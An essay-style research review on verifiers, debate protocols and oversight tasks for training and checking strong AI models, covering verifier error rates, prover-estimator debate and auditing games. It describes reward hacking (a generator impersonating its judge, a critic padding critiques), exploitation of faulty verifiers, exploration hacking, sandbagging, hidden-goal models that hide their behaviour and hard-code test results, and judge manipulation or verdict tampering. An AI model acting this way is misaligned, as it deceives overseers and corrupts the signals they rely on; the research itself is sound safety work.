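In a blog post, Alperen Keles objects that easy checking is not enough, because a verifier has to reveal progress as well as success. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the primes together, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how to find the right one. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a graded score, but this doesn't help a model that fails every time.

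### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from having its answers checked. One model, f, writes many answers to each question. A second model, g, which may be the same one, scores them, and a filter keeps the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

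J is the share of answers that are correct. If f is right 60% of the time and the answers that pass the filter are right 70% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 25%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work. With a suitable way of scoring answers, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in initial training. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 solved about 9% of small Sudoku puzzles, and its own checks raised that to 26%. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, even though checking a Sudoku takes much less work than solving one. On trivia questions, the largest model's checks changed its accuracy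 by less than half a point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

Two other findings matter for supervising strong models. The gap shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers and the verifier stayed the same. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers those models had accepted, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes.

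A positive gap means only that checking helps. In the Sudoku experiment, checking nearly tripled accuracy, but about three-quarters of the selected answers were still wrong.

### Why harder tasks need better verifiers

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a set of problems and 1% of them are correct. A verifier accepts all 100 correct attempts and 1% of the wrong ones, which adds another 99. Only about half of the accepted attempts are correct, even though the verifier is right 99% of the time.

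In general, if a share p of attempts is correct and the verifier has a false acceptance rate of f, then

correct share of accepted attempts = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct share of accepted attempts when f is 1% | Highest f that keeps 90% of accepted attempts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.011% |

When correct attempts become ten times rarer, the verifier has to make about ten times fewer false acceptances to keep the same quality.

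Many verifiers in use are far from these rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a program that matched final answers against a key accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. If 1% of attempts were correct, about 2.5% of the attempts the language model accepted would be correct.

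False acceptances can also mislead the proposer in asymmetric self-play. Bailey and colleagues' system favours theorems that the solver can barely prove. If Lean accepted one in eight wrong proofs, an impossible theorem would look barely provable, and the system would favour it.

The false acceptance rate also changes with the strength of the model being checked. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models' errors are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. Suppose the share of correct attempts rose from 20% to 60% over the same range. Checking would then raise accuracy from 20% to 44% for the weakest model, but only from 60% to 64% for the strongest.

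More attempts don't always make up for an inaccurate verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that retry programming problems until their code passes a set of tests. Code from weaker models was more likely to pass these tests and then fail more thorough ones. Some models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried.

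### When a second check helps

If a verifier's errors are random, repeating the check removes most of them. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers. A wrong answer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing two independent checks, so the second check raises the correct share of accepted attempts from 50% to 99%. If the errors are systematic, the same wrong answers pass every time, and the share stays at 50% after any number of checks.

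Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, covers both cases with one formula. Let α be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. After k checks,

correct share = p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

With random errors, α is 0.01 for every wrong answer, so αᵏ shrinks quickly as k grows. With systematic errors, α is 1 for one wrong answer in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so αᵏ averages 0.01 for every k. Most real verifiers probably fall in between. If 0.5% of wrong answers always pass and all other errors are random, the correct share can't exceed 67%, however large k is.

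Using several different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The "right" answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may really be mistakes by the crowd. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and neither different model families nor different instructions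 removed the shared errors.

### How training finds a verifier's mistakes

The acceptance arithmetic applies when a developer simply keeps the accepted answers. Reinforcement learning can tolerate more random error because it compares attempts at the same problem. If 1% of attempts are correct (p) and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong ones (f), about half of all rewards go to wrong answers, but a correct attempt is always rewarded and a wrong one only 1% of the time.

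Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the effect of verifier errors in a simplified model of training. If the verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the direction of learning depends only on t − f. Accuracy keeps rising if the difference is positive, although errors slow it down, and training makes the model worse if the difference is negative. Their programming experiments with random errors also showed learning change direction at zero. Tolerance for errors varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe one that still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but a different model collapsed at 30%.

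Systematic errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using a verifier they had deliberately corrupted. One version accepted any response containing "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then reason mostly correctly, but every attempt then earned the reward, so the reward gave no further signal for improvement. When the word was "python" instead, the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 86% with an accurate verifier, 64% with "Certainly" and below 1% with "python".

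The initial false acceptance rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept only close answers on one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because training now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate. Using an accurate verifier for one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from errors like "Certainly". With "python", they had to use the accurate verifier for every second step.

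An error can recur without being easy to exploit, though. Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or roughly a hundred automatically generated ones. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time and inflated the training reward by about 8 points. Yet models trained with them were only 0.2 points less accurate on new tasks than models trained with the larger set.

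The likely reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. In the "python" experiment, one habit earned the reward on every problem, whereas each gap in the programming tests was specific to a task. Zhang found no increase in false acceptances over 400 training steps, but a model that is larger or trained for longer might still learn a trick that works across tasks.

### Six requirements

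Along with the results from games and mathematics, this suggests six requirements for a verifier that can train a model beyond human ability.

- Correctness above human level: on hard cases, the verdict has to be right more often than the best experts are. Wei's condition that people agree is too weak for this, because they can all be wrong. A task that fails this requirement may still benefit from self-play, but only up to about the level of its judges.
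- Few exploitable errors: a verifier can reject many correct answers and still be useful, but one type of wrong answer that always passes can halt or reverse progress. Developers need to look for such errors throughout training, since the model's outputs keep changing.
- Affordable checks: each of Egashira and colleagues' small training runs checked 128,000 responses. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours of human work to grade 200 mathematical solutions. At that rate, people would need about 320,000 hours to grade one such run.
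- A supply of new tasks at the right difficulty: in Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. As it improves, something has to keep producing problems that are sound, relevant and just within reach.
- A match between the measured result and the real aim: even a proof that Lean accepts is only as useful as its formal statement. Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same software.
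- Validity on cases unlike the training set: one model built to check mathematical reasoning scored 78 on an established benchmark but 37 on Pandit and colleagues' harder problems.

### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking an answer is generally easier than finding one, these requirements may seem too strict. Sudoku is the standard example, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the argument to creative work, where a writer has to search a huge number of possibilities for something good and new, while a reader only has to judge the result. The paper acknowledges that such judgments are approximate, so using them to select work raises its expected quality but doesn't guarantee that it will be good.

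Pandit and colleagues' results offer some support. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a completely correct solution in only 4 of 72 attempts at competition problems. But when it judged whole solutions, the average of its accuracy on correct ones and its accuracy on incorrect ones was 78%, where guessing would score 50%. Weaker models were much less useful as checkers because they marked nearly every step as correct.

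Checking an answer is sometimes as hard as finding it, or harder. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a minute to invent and years to test. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that detecting some false claims takes about as much expertise as finding the right answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging a given answer than at writing the answer keys and test suites that automatic checking relies on. A model that writes its own tests may therefore pass on its blind spots to any model trained with those tests.

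The difficulty of verification depends on what the verifier has to establish. If someone claims that a program has a security flaw and provides an input that triggers it, the verifier can check the claim by running the program on that input. Showing that a program has no flaws can be far harder, because the verifier has to rule out every possible attack. Many alignment questions are hard in the same way, such as whether a model has any hidden goal. Training adds to the difficulty because it rewards any output the verifier accepts, even if it is wrong.

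Even where checking an answer is easier than finding one, the check may not be accurate enough. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems, and a judge accepts every correct answer and only 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is much better at checking than the model is at solving, yet only about 9% of the answers it accepts are correct.

The most promising response is to have the model supply evidence along with its answer. For example, a person who sees only the product of two large primes may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors, but the check becomes easy if the model also provides the primes. Interactive proofs take this further by letting a weak checker question a much stronger prover.

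## Can debate make a weak judge accurate enough?

Debate is a form of self-play in which two copies of a model argue in front of a weaker judge. In theory, this lets the judge settle questions it could never answer alone. But in the best practical result so far, debate only kept a weak judge's verdicts from getting steadily worse during training and made the trained model about two percentage points more accurate. The experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, and neither it nor related experiments showed a debater outperforming expert humans.

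### How a judge can settle a question it cannot answer

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. In a simple version, one copy of a model, Alice, answers a question, and another copy, Bob, argues that the answer is wrong. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides who wins. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The method assumes that a false answer has a flaw, and that a debater who finds the flaw can get the judge to see it.

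Suppose the judge has to decide the total of 1,048,576 numbers but doesn't have time to add them up. Alice states a total and a subtotal for each half of the list. If her total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one subtotal is wrong too. Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds one number is left, and the judge checks it against the list. Bob can expose a false total if he has added up the list himself, and Alice can defend a true total if she has done the same.

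In complexity theory, a polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single helper gives this judge evidence, such as the prime factors of a number, the judge can settle the class of questions called NP. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that two debaters who play perfectly extend this to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

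A board game shows why a second debater helps so much. To find out whether White can force a win in a game of 40 moves, with 30 options at each move, a computer might have to consider 30^40 lines of play, or about 10^59. In a debate, Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge only has to read the final position. If both play perfectly, Alice wins if and only if White can force a win.

As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), cross-examination raises the limit again, to a class called NEXP. This class includes questions whose answers have proofs too long for any judge to read. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it hard to keep a false story consistent.

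These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the board game, even an honest debater might have to search all 10^59 lines to know which move to play. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids this problem for tasks that a debater can carry out step by step, such as adding up a list. Finding a forced win generally isn't such a task. In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her steps, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs roughly as much computation as the task takes, even if a dishonest opponent can use exponentially more.

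### When neither debater can find the flaw

An honest debater can still lose if the opposing argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which emerged in debates between people.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob has run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that exactly one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, but not which one. If he has to pick one to challenge, he has one chance in a thousand of finding the false one, and his odds get worse each time the debate narrows further. Alice can make this argument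 without knowing which claim is false.

In this case, Bob could explain the quick test to the judge instead. A long argument that an AI system is safe may have no such shortcut. The judge also can't believe Bob whenever he says there is a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about every sound argument.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of picking one to attack. In the example, he can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The remaining 0.1% chances add up to 1, which matches what he knows. To win, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do without finding the factor, so her obfuscated argument no longer works.

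But suppose the number is prime. The correct probability is then 100% for every range, so each of Bob's estimates is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet together they reverse the conclusion. An honest Alice would struggle to win by exposing such tiny errors. The protocol therefore has to assume that small changes in the probabilities don't change the answer, which Buhl and colleagues call a stability assumption. This may hold for a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but it doesn't hold for a chain of a thousand claims that all have to be true.

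When the assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is safer than a false answer but doesn't help anyone who needed one. Alice also has to know how to defend her smaller claims correctly, so the method can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. We don't yet know how many real research questions meet these conditions, and the method's value depends more on that number than on the theorem.

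### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The theory describes debaters at their best, which may differ from what training produces. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on the verdicts of a model judge.

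They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept frozen. When the judge tried to solve the test problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The larger model began slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. Each round of debate had four steps:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
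2. Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.
4. Training updates the shared model on its attempts at both roles.

For comparison, they trained a lone generator, which wrote solutions for the same judge without a critic. They also trained a model directly on the answer key to see how well it could do. For the lone generator and the debaters, they used the answer key only to measure performance, not to give rewards.

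On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the lone generator, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

This version of PGR uses the lone generator's accuracy as its baseline, whereas Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's. With the judge's 66.7% accuracy as the baseline, the lone generator recovered a little over half of the gap and debate recovered about three-quarters, so most of the improvement over the judge didn't require debate.

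After its accuracy peaked, the lone generator kept increasing its reward through reward hacking while its accuracy fell. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. This stability matters more than two extra points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects, then

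MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts all of those along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.40 because it rejects just 5 of the wrong answers. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it evaluated a lone generator and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

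The lone generator learned blatant tricks, such as declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was in the game, Alice didn't develop the same habits, but still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

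### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. The game became stable only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held up.

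Some researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Zero-sum scoring doesn't stop a player from winning with a trick that fools the judge, such as writing a long critique. This is an important difference from Go, where fixed rules determine the winner. A 150-word limit would rule out long critiques, but some real errors take more words than that to explain.

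Bob's instructions made little difference to his behaviour. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding earned him nothing. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

Another experiment suggests that the judge limited Bob more than his own knowledge did. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob to say whether a solution was correct, he learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. A critic may reach the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because arguments rarely change the judge's votes or because those votes are noisy.

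Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped a weaker judge but not the normal one. In one test, the judge had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its verdicts were most reliable when Alice could reply, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched its level under the normal judge with a critique alone. However, the arguments fell short of honest debate, as Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and Alice answered in capital letters.

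Progress stopped about 40% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training to see whether the players were going in circles, as naive self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. They found no clear cycles, but every opponent came from the same training run, so the test could not reveal the kind of weakness that a specially trained adversary found in KataGo.

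### Why the experiments disagree

Several other teams have tested debate, with results that at first seem to conflict. Part of the reason is that they optimised different things.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. It could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

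Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a "consultant", which argued for one answer without an opponent, to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate. The judge did almost as well as with debate when it read two consultants' arguments side by side, each written without seeing the other's case. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge seeing both sides, and less from the rebuttals.

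That experiment tested whether debate can convey information the judge lacks. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could see the whole problem but needed help with the reasoning. Debate has generally looked better when the debaters can see something the judge can't. According to Buhl and colleagues, most of the cases where debate didn't help had fewer rounds or a smaller information gap.

The study closest to the mathematics experiment is by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions in the Wells study became more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. They attribute the difference between the two experiments' results to how hard the problems were. The model in the Wells study, Qwen3-30B, could already solve nearly all of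 the study's easier problem set. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to cut the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) so that it had something left to learn.

This explanation is untested but plausible, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report and so has more to gain from inventing some. The word limits probably matter too, since an unrestricted critic quickly took over in the other experiment.

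*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, raises a different doubt, about whether the critic needs training at all. Instead of training anything, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each pair. Perfect play would select the solution that survives its harshest critique:

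max over solutions a of min over critiques c of J(a, c)

where J is the probability that the judge gives to the solution being correct. To imitate partial training, the group calculated what would happen if each player drew n samples at random and kept the best one. If a pool holds N solutions, the one with rank k, counting from the worst, comes out on top with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

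With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random pick. The group could then strengthen either player separately.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, but adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in Lean. Choosing the strongest critiques was no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error.

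That conflicts with a preliminary finding from the mathematics experiment, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than the generator alone. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning carries habits from one problem to the next. If impersonating the judge works on every problem, the model will learn to do it during training, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose it. Selecting among 50 solutions to a single problem can't teach the model a trick that works across problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and adds that its 28 problems may have been too few and too easy to show a small benefit from a stronger critic.

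Elasky and colleagues (2026) also studied debate without training and, as Kenton and colleagues summarise it, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a critic can't point out an error it can't spot. But an experiment without training misses some of debate's benefit. In the mathematics experiment, much of that benefit appeared only as training went on, because a lone generator gradually learns to fool its judge.

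| Study | What the researchers optimised | What the judge lacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Both debaters, by training | The text of the story | Judge four points more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Generator and critic, by training | Mathematical ability | More accurate solutions, but more reward hacking |
| Kenton and colleagues | Generator and critic, by training | Mathematical ability | Solutions two points more accurate, and less reward hacking |
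| Arcadia Alignment | Solutions and critiques, by selection | Ability on code, puzzles and proofs | Critic helped; a stronger critic made no clear difference |

### Every test had an answer key

The researchers could measure these effects only because they knew the answers. Some of the experiments also relied on those answers in less obvious ways. For example, Arnesen and colleagues always had one debater defend the correct answer and the other defend the most tempting wrong one. On a real research question, both debaters might be defending wrong answers.

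Good test questions are also scarce. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated answer labels were often wrong and that three datasets were dropped because of poor answers. On four others, the models already did as well as the labels could measure. A useful test needs problems that are still hard for the debaters but have answers reliable enough to catch the judge's mistakes, and it becomes harder to meet both requirements as models improve.

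None of these results shows a debater surpassing expert humans. The Llama debaters had an advantage over their judge only because they could read the story, which any person could also have read. On problems written for school students, the Gemini model did worse than the same model with an answer key. The experiments do show a model becoming better than its judge, which is necessary for superhuman performance but far from sufficient. A person judging a much stronger model may also make different kinds of mistakes from a small model judging a larger one with similar training.

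### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, sketched one for an AI system that does alignment research inside a company and might try to sabotage it. The sketch is also Irving's most detailed case for debate among the works discussed here. A developer would have to defend four claims:

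1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising past a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

KataGo's lasting weakness is a reason to doubt that a developer could establish the claim about equilibrium. In debate, a model might also deliberately avoid arguments that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back. This training is similar to the test that exposed KataGo's weakness, and it would also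 test for ordinary weaknesses.

Even at equilibrium, the error rate can be low only if the judge usually rewards correct answers. The sketch assumes this about human input, and also assumes that no obfuscated argument can win. The mathematics experiment is directly relevant to the first assumption, because a critic that can win by writing more has found a systematic error in the judge. At the equilibrium of that game, both players would be good at persuading the judge, but only partly because they were right. The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgments.

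The claims about use depend on keeping the stakes of each decision low. In the sketch, one copy of the system advises researchers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. If ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions, then with a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than

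ρk√T

Four times as many decisions would therefore only double the limit on the loss. But if a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ would be so large that the limit would be too high to be reassuring. The formula also requires a perfect signal, which debate doesn't supply.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument from this sketch, but they are hopeful that better techniques would help. Irving has since become chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on aligning superintelligence. In August 2026, he discussed these methods with Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

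If Irving is right, the gaps in the sketch are research problems that people can solve one at a time, and a debate method that bounds the error rate of a slightly superhuman system could help with the rest. If Yudkowsky is right, the institutions that would have to close those gaps can't do it. We can't tell from the experiments which view is right, because the debaters were not superhuman. A much more capable debater might also win in ways that no experiment has tested and a word limit would not prevent, such as manipulating a human judge or tampering with the computer that records the verdict.

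## Which oversight tasks come with known answers?

Debate tries to make a judge more reliable on questions the judge can't answer alone, but for some oversight tasks the answer is available from another source. A developer can plant a flaw and ask a model to find it, run a program that measures what a model does, or ask for a proof. Two models can also compete as attacker and defender, although someone still has to decide which attacks succeeded. These tasks suit self-play better than most alignment tasks do. But experiments on code suggest that skill at finding planted flaws carries over only partly to natural ones, and there are hardly any natural cases of hidden goals with known answers to test on.

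### Bugs that people planted

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT on the reward model's scores.

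People still judged the critiques, but the planted bugs made this easier because a contractor who knows where the bug is can quickly see whether a critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On natural errors in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This isn't superhuman performance, because McAleese and colleagues think some people could still have done better. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent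 ones.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer into its programming system, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code. Programmers changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on Codex-written changes. These figures don't measure how many of the bugs it finds, since nobody knows how many it missed.

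In a self-play version, one copy of a model would plant bugs in working programs and another would look for them. A bug is real if the program passes its tests before the edit and fails them afterwards. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a similar system in which the second copy repairs the bug. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a frozen teacher that attempts the same repairs as the model in training. The teacher's results could help distinguish a hard bug from one that nobody could fix.

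Planted bugs do well on several of the six requirements for a verifier. The answer is known in advance, so the verdict can be right even when experts would miss the bug. Tests take few resources to run, and the planter can make the bugs harder to find as the finder improves.

The finder's most likely exploit is to report everything that looks suspicious. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. A penalty for false alarms would help, but scoring strictly against the answer key would also penalise the finder for reporting a real bug that nobody planted, so someone would have to check any report that doesn't match a planted bug. Whether the task meets the two remaining requirements, that the measured result matches the real aim and that the verifier is valid on new kinds of case, depends on how closely planted bugs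 resemble natural ones.

### Models with hidden goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game, in which the model had learned to exploit reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

People can play each auditing game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI auditors can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents. One solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could combine the findings of several agents.

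Some goals are harder to uncover. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors couldn't identify the sandbagging models just by interacting with them from the outside.

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. Training also made the models less likely to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any guess was right.

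| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A method for pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

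Some tools made the auditor worse. Models pushed towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, so the auditor followed false leads. In other cases, the auditor had good evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. For example, one tool showed internal activity related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

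For self-play, one copy of a model would choose a behaviour and train it into a second copy, and a third would investigate the second. The first copy would win if the third failed. But the first could then win by choosing a goal that never affects what the second does, so each round would need a check that the behaviour appears. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios per model to check this.

As with bugs, the planter knows the answer, so an auditor could in principle become better than any person. But checking the auditor takes much more compute than it does with bugs, because every new puzzle requires training a model. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents. A planter would therefore supply new puzzles far more slowly than a proposer that only has to write a theorem.

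The verdict is also easier to exploit than a failed test because a language model compares the guesses with the answer, so an investigator might learn to make guesses vague enough to match almost anything. The investigator could also lose for reporting a real problem that nobody planted, because the original model may already have had undesirable behaviors.

### Questions that a program can answer

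In July 2026, Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposed a different way to get answers, by running experiments on a model. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* is a plan to train a separate AI overseer on the results of a very large number of these experiments. Each experiment is a program, and the overseer learns to predict its output.

The plan's main example asks when a model sandbags. The program has four steps:

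1. It takes a description of a kind of task, such as "moderate-difficulty coding tasks", and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit.
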